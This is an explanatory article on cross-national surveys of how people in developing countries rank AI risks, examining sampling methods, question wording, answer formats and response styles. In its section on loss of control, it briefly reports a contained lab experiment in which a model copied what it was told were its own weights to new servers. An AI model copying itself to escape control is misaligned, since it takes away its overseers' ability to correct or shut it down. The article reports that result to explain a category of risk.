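# How publics and experts in developing countries rank AI risks: the survey evidence

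## The question and the terms it uses

Public-opinion surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) record what people expect from the technology and what worries them about it. For years researchers ran them mostly in rich countries. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) called the Global South "starkly underrepresented" in these surveys. The term refers loosely to the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Pollsters now also question people in India, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil, Indonesia and dozens of other countries.

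A common claim in debates on AI governance is that people in developing countries rank the risks of AI differently from Western publics and from experts, so broader participation would change which risks governments deal with first. Survey answers can help assess this claim. AI governance here means the laws, standards, safety tests and international agreements that governments and companies use to try to limit harm from AI.

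### Why the question arises

A few countries build nearly all the leading AI systems. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), 40 scientists counted 59 notable AI models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives lower counts of 50 for the United States and 30 for China, with South Korea third at 5. According to the panel, the United States also has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 percent.

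Expertise on AI safety is slightly more spread out. Of the English-language articles on the subject from 2019 to 2024, 21 percent had an author at an American organisation, 12 percent had an author in China and 5 percent had an author in Germany, according to *AI safety*, an online research tracker from the Emerging Technology Observatory.

Participation in rule-making follows a similar pattern. Global Issues' *The Risks Artificial Intelligence Pose for the Global South* (2025) cites a UN finding on a sample of AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries, all in the Global North, took part in every initiative in the sample, while 118, most of them in the Global South, took part in none. If people in the absent countries have different fears, the agenda may leave those fears out.

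### The claim and its three parts

LaForge (2024), an analyst at the think tank New America, gives one of the clearest statements of the claim in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*. LaForge wrote that countries with advanced AI industries worry mainly about misuse, a term LaForge uses broadly to include weapons, disinformation and loss of human control, while developing countries worry more about "missed use", the risk of missing out on what AI could do for their farms, clinics and schools. LaForge wanted the risks that matter to developing countries to get equal weight, and those countries to have a prominent say in setting the agenda at the UN and the G20.

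Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, draws a newer and different distinction, between model risks and deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system is capable of, such as deceiving its evaluators or helping with a biological weapon. Deployment risks appear when an institution uses the system, and they include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of finance and a medical translation tool that fails in a language nobody tested. Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, accepts that model risks are legitimate but objects that most international efforts measure little else. Other work, such as Abungu's *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argues in the other direction.

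People who agree that the rankings differ sometimes disagree about how. LaForge treats job displacement as a problem already apparent in the Global South but still largely speculative in the United States and Europe. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) instead lists employment as a Western concern, alongside privacy, algorithmic bias and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Neither LaForge nor Orembo cites a poll of what the public fears most. When they write about what "countries" worry about, they may well mean governments and specialists, and surveys of the public may or may not support their claims.

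The claim as usually made runs together three statements, each of which could be true or false:

1. The rankings differ. Faced with the same risks, people in developing countries put them in another order than Western publics or experts do.
2. The difference survives once one allows for sampling and wording. Dreksler and colleagues warn that survey results depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, whom they sample and when. A gap between Nigeria and Canada might come from an online panel that misses every Nigerian without internet access, or from two questionnaires that describe the same risk in different words.
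3. Priorities would follow the rankings if these people had more say. For that, somebody has to carry the public's ranking into the negotiations, and the negotiators have to be able to act on it.

Bad sampling can hide a difference between populations as easily as it can create one. If the panels in Lagos and London both consist largely of young graduates, their answers may match even if the views of the two populations differ. Matching raw figures therefore need the same checks as differing ones.

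Priorities might also change independently of public rankings. According to Orembo, most Global South governments at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, argued over power and capacity. A delegate from Pakistan observed that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Governments with such demands could change the agenda regardless of which risks worry their citizens. Citizens could also rank the risks quite differently from Western publics, and their governments could ignore them.

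### Which countries count as developing

"Developing countries" means the economies that the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income, based on gross national income per person. For its 2026 fiscal year, the World Bank set the upper limit for middle income at $13,935, using 2024 incomes. It revises the groups every July. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains the latest revision, which moved Viet Nam and the Philippines from lower-middle to upper-middle income. Both still count as developing countries under this definition.

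Most people in developing countries live in middle-income ones. Less than 10 percent of the world's population now lives in low-income countries, according to Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?*, which also notes that average income does not show how income is distributed within a country. For example, a software engineer in Bengaluru and a farm labourer in Bihar both count as respondents from a lower-middle-income country.

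Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Mapped* notes that China still belongs to the upper-middle-income group, so it is a developing country by this definition. It is also the world's second-largest producer of leading AI models. An average across developing countries that includes China therefore mixes people in a country whose companies build these models with people in countries that import nearly all of theirs. Where a survey covers China, it helps to look at the Chinese figures separately.

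"Western samples" means survey samples from North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. The term excludes some high-income countries, such as Japan and South Korea. Many pollsters use their own groupings, such as "emerging economies", and the comparison becomes less reliable the more their lists differ from the World Bank's.

### Misuse and loss of control

Everyday misuse means using AI for fraud, impersonation, deepfakes or false information. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made recording or image that shows a real person saying or doing something they didn't. In a typical case, a scammer clones the voice of someone's relative and calls to ask for money. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes incidents in which ordinary people sent small sums to someone posing as a loved one, and others in which executives authorised transfers of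 millions. The United Nations panel gives an East African example, a scam conducted in a local language through mobile money (payment accounts held on a phone). The panel worries that safeguards may not fit local patterns of use, and that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English.

Large-scale misuse means using AI for attacks that could harm very many people at once. The case specialists discuss most is someone with no laboratory training using a model's help to make and release a dangerous pathogen. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop such a weapon. A cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity would also count. The border with everyday misuse is rough, because a million cloned-voice calls may do more total damage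 than one failed attack on a power grid, and a forged video can reach a whole electorate. The two categories differ in how much harm a single act could do to life and basic services.

Loss of control is AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot correct or stop. In one laboratory experiment that Bengio and colleagues report, researchers gave a model access to code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), told it they were its own, and left it an opportunity to copy them to new servers. The model copied them. The experiment was contained, but if a system did the same on the open internet and kept running on machines that nobody could find or switch off, that would be loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They leave out the slower process in which people hand so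 many decisions to AI that their own control weakens. A survey respondent who ticks "humans losing control of AI" could have either in mind.

Job loss, LaForge's missed use and most of Orembo's deployment risks fit none of these categories. Job loss, for example, can follow from lawful use of systems that work as intended. This matters for the test because a pollster who asks people to rank job loss, deepfakes and loss of control gives them no way to say that their main fear is being left out. People in two countries could rank that list the same way and still differ on the point the advocates care about.

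### Level of worry and order of worries

Suppose pollsters ask people in two countries about three AI risks. In the first country, 80% worry about job loss, 60% about scams and 40% about loss of control. In the second, the figures are 50%, 30% and 10%. People in the first country are more likely to worry about every risk, and four times as likely to worry about loss of control, but the order of the risks is the same in both countries. A government that set priorities by its public's ranking would start with job loss in either country.

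If instead three in ten people in the second country worried about loss of control, two in ten about scams and one in ten about job loss, loss of control would rank first there. Yet a smaller share of people would worry about it than in the first country, where it ranks last.

The claim about governance priorities concerns the order in which people rank AI risks, but much of the evidence that people quote for it concerns their overall level of concern, and that evidence is mixed. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) cited a 2021 poll by the Lloyd's Register Foundation in which distrust of AI was greatest in lower-income countries. Dreksler and colleagues found that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. Both findings may be right for the countries and years they cover, but neither shows which risk people rank first.

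Small gaps between risks also call for some care. If 52 percent of a sample of a thousand people worry about scams and 50 percent worry about job loss, a second sample could easily reverse their order.

### Perceived risk, actual risk and the role of experts

A survey measures perceived risk, which is how likely or how serious people think a harm is. Actual risk is how likely and how serious the harm is, and for AI there is often little evidence to check perceptions against. Bengio and colleagues note that victims of AI-enabled fraud tend to keep quiet out of embarrassment, and systematic figures on its frequency are scarce. Specialists disagree sharply about whether loss of control could plausibly lead to catastrophes such as human extinction. The United Nations panel found that research on AI's impacts comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings, so the gap in knowledge is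 probably widest for developing countries.

The limited evidence suggests that actual risk varies from place to place. The panel cites data showing that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 percent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. It also judges the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse, because countries there have less capacity to limit the damage. An unusual ranking can therefore be accurate, but it can also partly reflect news coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of which AI risks the media cover in different regions, assumes that coverage shapes what the public perceives as a danger. A ranking of worries is good evidence of what people want addressed, but weak evidence of which harm is largest.

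The claim is also hard to test because it compares the publics of developing countries with two groups at once, Western publics and experts. If ordinary people everywhere ranked scams above biological weapons and specialists everywhere did the reverse, a comparison of the Kenyan public with American researchers would show a wide gap that had nothing to do with geography. A fair comparison is between the publics of different places, or between their experts.

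Developing countries have experts who could be surveyed. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria all nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, and the UN panel has members from Ethiopia, Uganda, Nigeria, India and Brazil, with a co-chair from the Philippines. But a joint report does not show how each of them would rank the risks individually. The word "expert" can also mean a machine-learning researcher, a labour economist or a lawyer who handles complaints about digital identity schemes, and people in these fields might well disagree about which risk to rank first, even within the same city.

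## Which surveys exist and whom they reached

Since 2024, pollsters have run at least nine cross-national surveys that asked people in developing countries about AI. For some surveys, interviewers visited people's homes and read the questions aloud, while for others, members of online panels filled in a form. These methods reach different people, especially in countries where many adults are offline.

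### The main cross-national surveys

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American organisation, ran two of the largest surveys. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on the first, which covered 25 countries. Pew asked how much people had heard about AI, whether its growing use made them more concerned or more excited, and whom they trusted to regulate it. None of these questions named a particular risk. The second survey, in 2026, covered 37 countries, adding Bangladesh, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, the Philippines, Ghana, Peru and six others. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports results from this survey, including expectations about jobs and economic inequality. Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people for the second survey, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International,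 2026). Neither survey included China.

Two unrelated organisations use the name Gallup. The American company Gallup runs the World Poll, to which it added questions on AI in 2026 in partnership with Microsoft. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) gives results for the first 37 countries. The Gallup International Association is a separate network of national polling firms. *AI job fears vary across regions*, in The Express Tribune, reports that the network's members interviewed 60,458 adults in 61 countries for its latest End-of-Year Survey, which included a question about AI taking people's jobs. Gallup's survey is also easy to confuse with Pew's, because both cover 37 countries, both came out in September 2026, and Gallup directs part of Pew's fieldwork abroad.

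Universities and companies ran or funded the rest. The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a network of academic survey teams, devoted its 2024 module to digital societies. The market-research firm Ipsos publishes a yearly AI Monitor and runs a separate survey for Google. Public First, a British polling firm, surveyed people in 15 countries in 2026, and the accounting firm KPMG paid for a study led by the University of Melbourne.

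| Survey | Fieldwork | Countries | Sample | Interview method | Specific risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew 2025, Poushter and colleagues | January–April 2025; June in the US | 25 | 28,333, plus 5,023 in the US | Face-to-face in 10 countries, telephone in 13, mainly online in the US and Australia | None |
| Pew 2026, Lippert | February–June 2026 | 37 | More than 50,000 | Face-to-face, telephone and online | Job loss, inequality |
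| Gallup–Microsoft World Poll, Diego-Rosell | 2026 | 37 so far | Usually about 1,000 per country | Usually telephone or face-to-face | – |
| Gallup International, The Express Tribune | October 2025–January 2026 | 61 | 60,458 | Online in 37 countries, face-to-face in 13, telephone in 11 | Loss of one's own job |
| ISSP digital societies module | 2024 round | 29 | Usually 1,000 or more per country | Varies by country; random samples | – |
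| Ipsos AI Monitor (yearly; figures for the 2025 edition) | March–April 2025 | 30 | 23,216 | Online, but mostly face-to-face in India | Job loss, disinformation |
| Google–Ipsos (2024 wave) | September–October 2024 | 21 | About 21,000 | Online | Few; mainly use and benefits |
| Public First | 2026 | 15 | – | – | – |
| KPMG–Melbourne | November 2024–January 2025 | 47 | About 48,000 | Online | A long list, including job loss, misinformation and cyber risks |

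Google and Microsoft sell AI products, and KPMG sells advice on using them. The fieldwork for their surveys can still be sound, but a sponsor can influence the questions, and a company may be more interested in what customers hope for than in what they fear.

The surveys also group countries differently. KPMG and Melbourne follow the International Monetary Fund's division into advanced and emerging economies, which puts Poland, Chile and Saudi Arabia among the emerging ones, although the World Bank classes all three as high-income. The Express Tribune counts Kazakhstan as an advanced economy, while the World Bank's list for fiscal 2026 classes it as upper-middle-income. Pew uses the World Bank's groups. On the fiscal 2026 list, 9 of the 25 places in Pew's first round and 19 of the 37 in its second are developing countries.

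### Face-to-face, telephone and online samples

In 2025 Pew interviewed people face-to-face in India, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Indonesia. An interviewer who visits a home can reach someone with no phone, internet connection or schooling. Such interviews are slow and expensive, and pollsters often leave out remote or dangerous places. People may also give a stranger at the door the answer that sounds respectable. Pew used the same method in South Asia in 2026 (Pew Research Center, *India and Pakistan*, 2026). The Indian sample had 3,566 adults, more than three times the size of the samples in Pakistan and Bangladesh (Pew Research Center, 2026).

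Telephone polls reach people who are offline, but they miss those without a phone or a signal, and they can miss women in households where a husband or father keeps the only phone. Pew polls by telephone mostly in richer countries, where nearly everyone has a phone.

Online surveys use either people selected at random or people who signed up themselves. In the United States, Pew picks home addresses at random and mails the residents an invitation to join a panel. Nearly every adult has some chance of selection, and members who don't use the internet answer by telephone, as 181 of the 5,023 Americans did in June 2025. Most commercial online panels consist of people who signed up themselves, often in return for small rewards. Adults who are offline have no chance of being included in these panels, and the chance for anyone else is unknown.

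Western samples have weaknesses too. Pew puts the cumulative response rate of its American survey at 3 percent, which accounts for everyone who ignored the first letter, declined to join or later dropped out. Although people were initially selected at random, the few who remain may not think like the rest.

The gap is more serious in some countries than in others. In Brazil most adults use the internet, so an online panel leaves out a minority, who tend to be older and poorer. In Kenya and Nigeria it leaves out a much larger share of the population. India and Indonesia lie in between, with wide differences between city and countryside.

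In its standard methods note, Ipsos describes its online samples in Brazil, Indonesia and several other countries as more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population, and advises readers to treat the results as the views of the more "connected" part of society. Its Indian sample is also urban, though Ipsos interviews most of those respondents in person. South Africa was the only African country in the 2025 AI Monitor. KPMG and Melbourne covered Nigeria, along with India and Brazil, but only online, so their Nigerian figures describe Nigerians who belong to online panels.

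Gallup International's members surveyed 26 countries with random samples and 33 with quota samples, and used another non-random method for the remaining two samples. In quota sampling, the pollster sets targets for age, sex or region and accepts whoever is available until each target is full. Four of the 61 samples covered only cities. The Express Tribune gives these counts but doesn't list the methods by country, so readers cannot tell whether a difference between two countries reflects their populations or the use of in-person interviews at home in one and web forms in the other.

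An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 60 percent of a country's adults are online and 40 percent are offline. An online poll finds that 60 percent of its respondents worry about AI scams, but only 30 percent of the offline adults do. The national figure is then

0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 36 + 12 = 48 percent.

The poll is 12 points too high. Interviewing ten times as many panel members would leave it 12 points too high.

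The ranking of worries can also change. Suppose 55 percent of respondents in the same poll worry about job loss, as do 50 percent of offline adults. The national figure for job loss is then 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 50 = 53 percent. Scams rank first in the online sample, but job loss ranks first nationally. If being offline lowered every worry by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, so an unrepresentative sample can sometimes still rank worries correctly.

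Pollsters try to correct for such gaps by weighting, or counting the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily. If a panel has too few rural women over 50, the pollster can count each one's answers four times. But the women on the panel all use the internet and are willing to answer surveys, so weighting works only to the extent that their answers resemble those of similar women who are offline.

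Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly had heard more about AI in every country surveyed, and were generally more likely to be mainly excited about it. An online sample therefore probably understates general concern, but it may overstate concern about job loss. The News International reports that adults under 35 in India and Indonesia fear job losses more than older people do, and that the Pew researcher Moira Fagan linked greater awareness of AI to a stronger belief that it will eliminate jobs. A young, well-informed online panel in Jakarta could thus rank job loss too high and other worries too low.

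In 2025, Pew conducted face-to-face interviews in all nine developing countries, but Israel was the only high-income country where it did so. Comparing a developing country with a Western one therefore also means comparing in-person interviews with telephone or web responses. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) advises caution when comparing across methods, because the effect is negligible on some questions and pronounced on others. Pew has not established which is true of its AI questions.

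### Countries that pollsters rarely reach

Neither Pew round included a low-income country. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the 2026 survey included Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Some of these are among the poorest places in the survey, but all are middle-income, even Kenya, with an output of only about $2,200 per person. The KPMG and Melbourne survey had no low-income country either.

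Surveys hardly ever cover countries such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, Mozambique, Sudan and Afghanistan. War, bad roads and many languages make interviews there expensive, and online panels barely exist. Gallup International publishes a separate figure for low-income economies, which is unusual, but an average of a few such countries is weak evidence about the rest.

Adding every low-income country to the surveys would change a global average little, because these countries have a small share of the world's people. Their absence matters more for the debate on participation. Each of their governments has a vote in the UN General Assembly, and there is almost no survey evidence on how their citizens would want them to use it.

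### People who have not heard of AI or have no opinion

Even a good sample can include people who don't know what AI is. Before asking for opinions in 2025, Pew's interviewers explained in one sentence that AI is designed to learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. They then asked how much the person had heard about it. The figures below, from Poushter and colleagues, are percentages of all adults.

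| Country | Had heard nothing about AI | Gave no answer on whether they had | Gave no answer on concern or excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 35 | 19 | 26 |
| Kenya | 49 | 4 | 10 |
| Nigeria | 32 | 6 | 20 |
| Brazil | 30 | 1 | 5 |
| Indonesia | 43 | 3 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| United States | 5 | 0 | 1 |

In Kenya, 49 percent of respondents had heard nothing about AI, yet only 10 percent gave no answer when Pew asked how its growing use made them feel. Even if everyone who gave no answer had heard nothing about AI, about four in five of those who had heard nothing still gave an opinion. In Indonesia the same calculation gives almost nine in ten.

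Their answers have some value, since someone can sensibly worry on hearing that machines are learning to do human tasks. But these people are reacting to one sentence from an interviewer, and their answers may well change once they have used a chatbot or received a call from a cloned voice. The answers are much weaker evidence of whether they worry more about scams than about loss of control.

When some people have never heard of AI, pollsters can still question everyone, as Pew did, but the results will include reactions formed on the spot. They can also question only people who have heard of AI, but then the results no longer describe the whole population. Where half the adults have never heard of AI, the other half is likely to be younger, more educated and more urban, much like an online panel. It also helps to separate people who use AI from those who have heard of it but don't use it,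 because the second group may have formed their opinions entirely from the news.

People who say they don't know cause a related difficulty. In a second invented example, 30 percent of adults polled on AI and employment expect fewer jobs, 30 percent expect no loss of jobs, and 40 percent are unsure. A newspaper could correctly report that 30 percent of adults expect fewer jobs, or that 50 percent of those with a view do. If everyone had a view, the share could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, depending on how many of the unsure came to expect job losses.

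The Express Tribune reported that only 13 percent of Pakistanis surveyed worried about AI replacing their work. The figure is low mostly because the question applied to so few of them. Fifty-two percent were not doing paid work, and nearly 26 percent gave no answer. Of the about 23 percent who said whether they were worried, 57 percent were.

A change in the share of respondents who give no opinion can also look like a change in opinion. According to Pew's topline figures, 74 percent of Indians had an unfavourable view of Pakistan in 2023 and 7 percent gave no opinion. A year later, the figures were 61 percent and 27 percent. The unfavourable share fell overall, but among Indians who gave an opinion it rose from 80 to 84 percent. Pew warns that some of its 2023 data from India are not directly comparable with later rounds for this reason.

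Leaving out people who are unsure doesn't solve the problem, because they are not a random group. In India, Indonesia and Kenya, adults aged 50 and over were less likely than those under 35 to answer Pew's question on awareness, so a percentage of "those with a view" gives young people more weight. The interview method also affects how many people answer. In 2025, almost everyone in the mostly online samples in the United States and Australia answered the question on concern. In most countries with telephone interviews, no more than 3 percent left it unanswered, compared with 5 to 26 percent, depending on the country, where interviews were face-to-face.

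Rankings can mislead mainly because some risks are easier to picture than others. A farmer who has never thought about AI escaping human control may answer "don't know" when asked about it, yet have a firm view on phone fraud. Loss of control would then rank lower by raw percentage because fewer people had an opinion on it, even if those who did were just as worried.

### Checks before comparing two countries

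Suppose a chart puts Nigeria at 55 percent and Canada at 48 percent on some worry about AI. These checks help to decide whether the gap is real:

- Find out which population each sample stands for. An online or city-only sample in Nigeria should not sit beside a national sample in Canada without a warning.
- Compare the interview methods. If they differ, look for a survey that used the same method in both countries, or at least for one with different methods that finds the same gap.
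- Look up how many people had never heard of AI, and whether the pollster left them out.
- Recalculate both figures among people with a view, and work out the lowest and highest values they could take if everyone had one. If the order of the two countries changes, the comparison depends on how one treats the unsure.
- Check the dates. Pew asked most countries about AI between January and April 2025 but asked Americans in June, and the gaps between different surveys run to a year or more.
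- With averages, check which countries are in the group and how much each one counts. Pew reports the median country, so India counts for as much as Greece. The median for 25 countries in 2025 and the one for 37 countries in 2026 can differ simply because Pew added 12 countries.
- Compare the gap with the sampling error. With two simple random samples of 1,000 people each and figures near 50 percent, chance alone can easily produce a difference of about 4 points. Face-to-face samples usually need a wider margin, because interviewers visit clusters of neighbouring homes and neighbours tend to resemble each other. For quota samples and panels that people join by themselves, the usual formula does not strictly apply.

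## How wording and answer formats shape the ranking

Surveys of two well-drawn samples can still produce different results because the pollsters asked different questions or because people understood the same question differently. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe an attempt to catch such misunderstandings before Gallup added AI questions to its World Poll. In November and December 2025, Gallup held cognitive interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, including both AI users and non-users. In a cognitive interview, people answer a draft question, then explain what they took it to mean and how they reached their answer.

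### What people understood by AI

When interviewers first asked what AI meant, without giving hints, most participants talked about chatbots. They often left out search tools, smart-home devices and the predictive systems that businesses run, and some South Africans called any AI tool "ChatGPT". Someone who pictures a chatbot is more likely to think of fake images or lost writing jobs than of the credit-scoring software that concerns Orembo, even if a lender has used that software to deny them a loan.

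Gallup also tried an abstract definition, which described AI as letting computers do things that usually require human thinking, but it confused people more than it helped them. The final questionnaire instead lists common uses, such as writing text, creating images and answering questions, and names tools that suit each country. People probably find this easier to follow, but it ties Gallup's results to generative AI, and to somewhat different products in each country. Pew's one-sentence explanation in 2025, about machines that learn human tasks, was closer to the definition Gallup dropped, so respondents to the two surveys may have had different technologies in mind, even in the same country.

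Another draft question was whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. Participants gave thoughtful answers, but many rejected the either/or choice. One Indian woman called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African man was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee. He was also uneasy about job losses in his country and feared that AI would "kill us" because it knows people's weaknesses.

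Gallup replaced the question with separate yes/no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry. The South African could then report both good and bad feelings, but not which were stronger, or whether he worried more about jobs or about being killed.

The final questionnaire also asks whether people have heard of AI, and those who haven't skip the questions on use and attitudes. Gallup still asks people who have heard of AI but don't use it about their attitudes, because many of them gave reasoned answers in the interviews. One in India explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data. Lau and Nugroho call these impressions encouraging but want to see the full World Poll before drawing firm conclusions. With about a dozen interviews per country, Gallup could find misunderstandings but not measure how common they are.

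Differences in format may help explain why two large surveys produced opposite headlines. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of Gallup's first 37 countries. Pew's 2025 question let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and Poushter and colleagues found that a median of 42 percent did. A median of 34 percent were more concerned, and 16 percent were more excited. Someone who feels both happy and worried can say yes to both feelings in Gallup's survey, but falls into Pew's middle group. The two surveys also covered different countries a year apart, and Gallup left out people who had never heard of AI, so format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

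A single word can change which country looks most worried. YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets* reports that in a December 2024 online survey, Indonesians were the most likely to describe themselves as "cautious" about AI's growing role, at 34 percent. "Concerned" was most common in France, the United States and Britain, at 25 to 27 percent. Indonesia's place among the more worried countries therefore depends on whether caution counts as worry, and at least a quarter of Indonesians surveyed were optimistic.

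### Four answer formats

Pollsters who want to know which AI risks worry people most can ask in four main ways.

| Format | What respondents do | What the answers can reveal | What they cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | Score each risk on its own | How strongly people feel about each risk | Which risk comes first for someone who gives them all the top score |
| Choosing a few from a list | Pick, say, two or three risks | Which risks many people place near the top | How strongly they feel, or the order of their picks |
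| Forced ranking | Put the risks in order, or choose one over another | Which risk people would put first if they had to choose | Whether they worry about any of them |
| Open-ended question | Answer in their own words | What comes to mind unprompted, including risks the pollster never thought of | Worries that people have but don't think to mention |

The same people can produce different rankings when the answer format changes. In an invented town of 100 adults, everyone rates three risks from 1 (not worried) to 5 (very worried).

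| | Scams | Job loss | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 people answer | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 30 people answer | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 25 people answer | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Average rating | 4.25 | 3.85 | 3.15 |
| People who would put it first | 25 | 45 | 30 |
| People who would put it in their top two | 100 | 70 | 30 |

Scams rank first by average rating and when people choose two risks, but last when they can name only one. Everyone in the town worries a good deal about scams, while the largest group fears job loss most. A government could reasonably start with either risk. But if a pollster asked for ratings in this town and for a single top worry in the next, the two rankings might differ even if people in both towns had the same worries.

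When respondents choose from a list, the results also depend on the options listed. In a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people, just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). This shows how AI ranks against other issues but not which AI risks worry people most, because someone afraid of layoffs and someone afraid of loss of control would both have picked the same item.

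In the autumn 2025 wave of the Google survey, Ipsos (2026) made people choose between advancing science through AI innovation and protecting affected industries through AI regulation. Fifty-eight percent chose innovation and 41 percent chose regulation. Respondents who wanted regulation to stop fraud rather than to protect industries had no suitable answer.

Giving people a list of answers can change which issue they say matters most. After the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked some voters to name the issue that had mattered most to them and gave others five issues to choose from. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 58 percent of voters with the list chose the economy, but only 35 percent of those without it named the economy. Without the list, 43 percent gave an answer that was not among the five. Only 8 percent did so with the list, although they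 could also volunteer other answers. Adding "other" to a list of AI risks therefore does little to make up for leaving a risk out.

Survey respondents can't choose a risk that isn't on the list. Someone whose main fear is being left out of AI's benefits has to pick another risk or decline to answer. If they pick another risk, it counts as their chief worry in the published ranking. Ferrario and Stantcheva, in *Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns*, point out that researchers can omit relevant options because they don't know about them. One way to avoid this is to ask an open-ended question in a small pilot and build the list from the most common answers. An international survey needs pilots in several of its countries, because a pilot in one place only shows what worries people there.

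How broadly a pollster describes each item also affects the ranking. In January 2002, Pew asked half of a sample of Americans whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52 percent chose domestic policy and 34 percent foreign policy. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism" for the other half, 33 percent chose domestic policy and 52 percent the war on terrorism. Pollsters could probably move loss of control up or down a list in the same way, by calling it "AI that nobody can switch off" in one survey and "insufficient human oversight" in another.

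The order of the list can also affect the ranking. Pew cites research that people surveyed by telephone tend to choose items they hear late, while people who fill in a form tend to choose items near the top. With a fixed order, the last risk on the list would gain in countries surveyed by telephone, and the first would gain in countries surveyed by web form. Good surveys randomise the order for each respondent, which spreads the effect evenly over the risks but doesn't remove it.

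Open-ended questions avoid the problem of a missing option, but respondents sometimes skip them. On Pew's American panel, the share who do so ranges from 3 percent to just over 50 percent, Asare-Marfo reports in *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*. Analysts also have to sort the replies, deciding, for example, whether "AI will take over" means job loss or loss of control. Couper, a survey researcher at the University of Michigan, notes that when colleagues asked Paul Lazarsfeld to settle a dispute over whether open or closed questions were better, he argued for using both. In a survey that does, the open question should come first, because people tend to repeat ideas they have just seen in a list.

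### Response styles and the rating scale

Some people have a habit of answering survey questions in a certain way whatever the subject, which researchers call a response style. People with an acquiescent style tend to agree with statements, those with an extreme style favour the ends of a scale, and others keep to the middle. Comparisons of average ratings assume that people respond only to a question's content. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) identifies response styles as a source of false differences between countries.

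These habits appear even in answers to factual questions, as He and van de Vijver (2016) found in *Response styles in factual items*, which covered 152,514 people in 22 countries. *Are acquiescent and extreme response styles related to low intelligence and education?*, an analysis of the World Values Survey, found that both styles were most common in less developed countries and, within most regions, more common among people who were older, poorer or less educated. Pew adds that less educated people agree more readily when an interviewer is present. Face-to-face polls in developing countries are therefore especially likely to overstate agreement with statements that AI is dangerous, and equally with statements that it is wonderful.

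Poorer countries don't all share one way of answering surveys, and neither do neighbouring countries. Research Live's *Lost in translation?* reports that Japanese respondents use the ends of scales less and the midpoint more, and that Chinese respondents differ from them significantly. Van Dijk and colleagues, who studied ISSP surveys in *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys* (2009), connect these habits with conformity and with national styles of communication. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles*, which covers 55 cultural groups in 33 nations, found that the people most inclined to agree under one answer format are not those most inclined to agree under another. An analyst therefore can't work out one correction for Nigeria and apply it to every survey.

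Response style can affect a comparison between countries. In an invented example, people in two countries rate their worry about three AI risks on a five-point scale.

| | Scams | Job loss | Loss of control | Country mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.43 |
| Country B | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.43 |
| A, minus its mean | +0.17 | +0.07 | −0.23 | 0 |
| B, minus its mean | −0.03 | +0.17 | −0.13 | 0 |

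Country A is less worried about loss of control, relative to other risks, than Country B is, even though its rating is higher (4.2 against 3.3). A's ratings are about a point higher for every risk, and subtracting each country's own mean leaves loss of control at −0.23 in A and −0.13 in B.

The subtraction removes a general habit of giving high scores, but it also removes any real difference in overall worry, and we cannot tell from the ratings alone how much of the one-point gap comes from habit. The subtraction never changes the order of risks within a country. Scams still come first in A, job loss still comes first in B, and loss of control still comes last in both. That order is more useful than the one-point gap for claims about which risks governments should deal with first.

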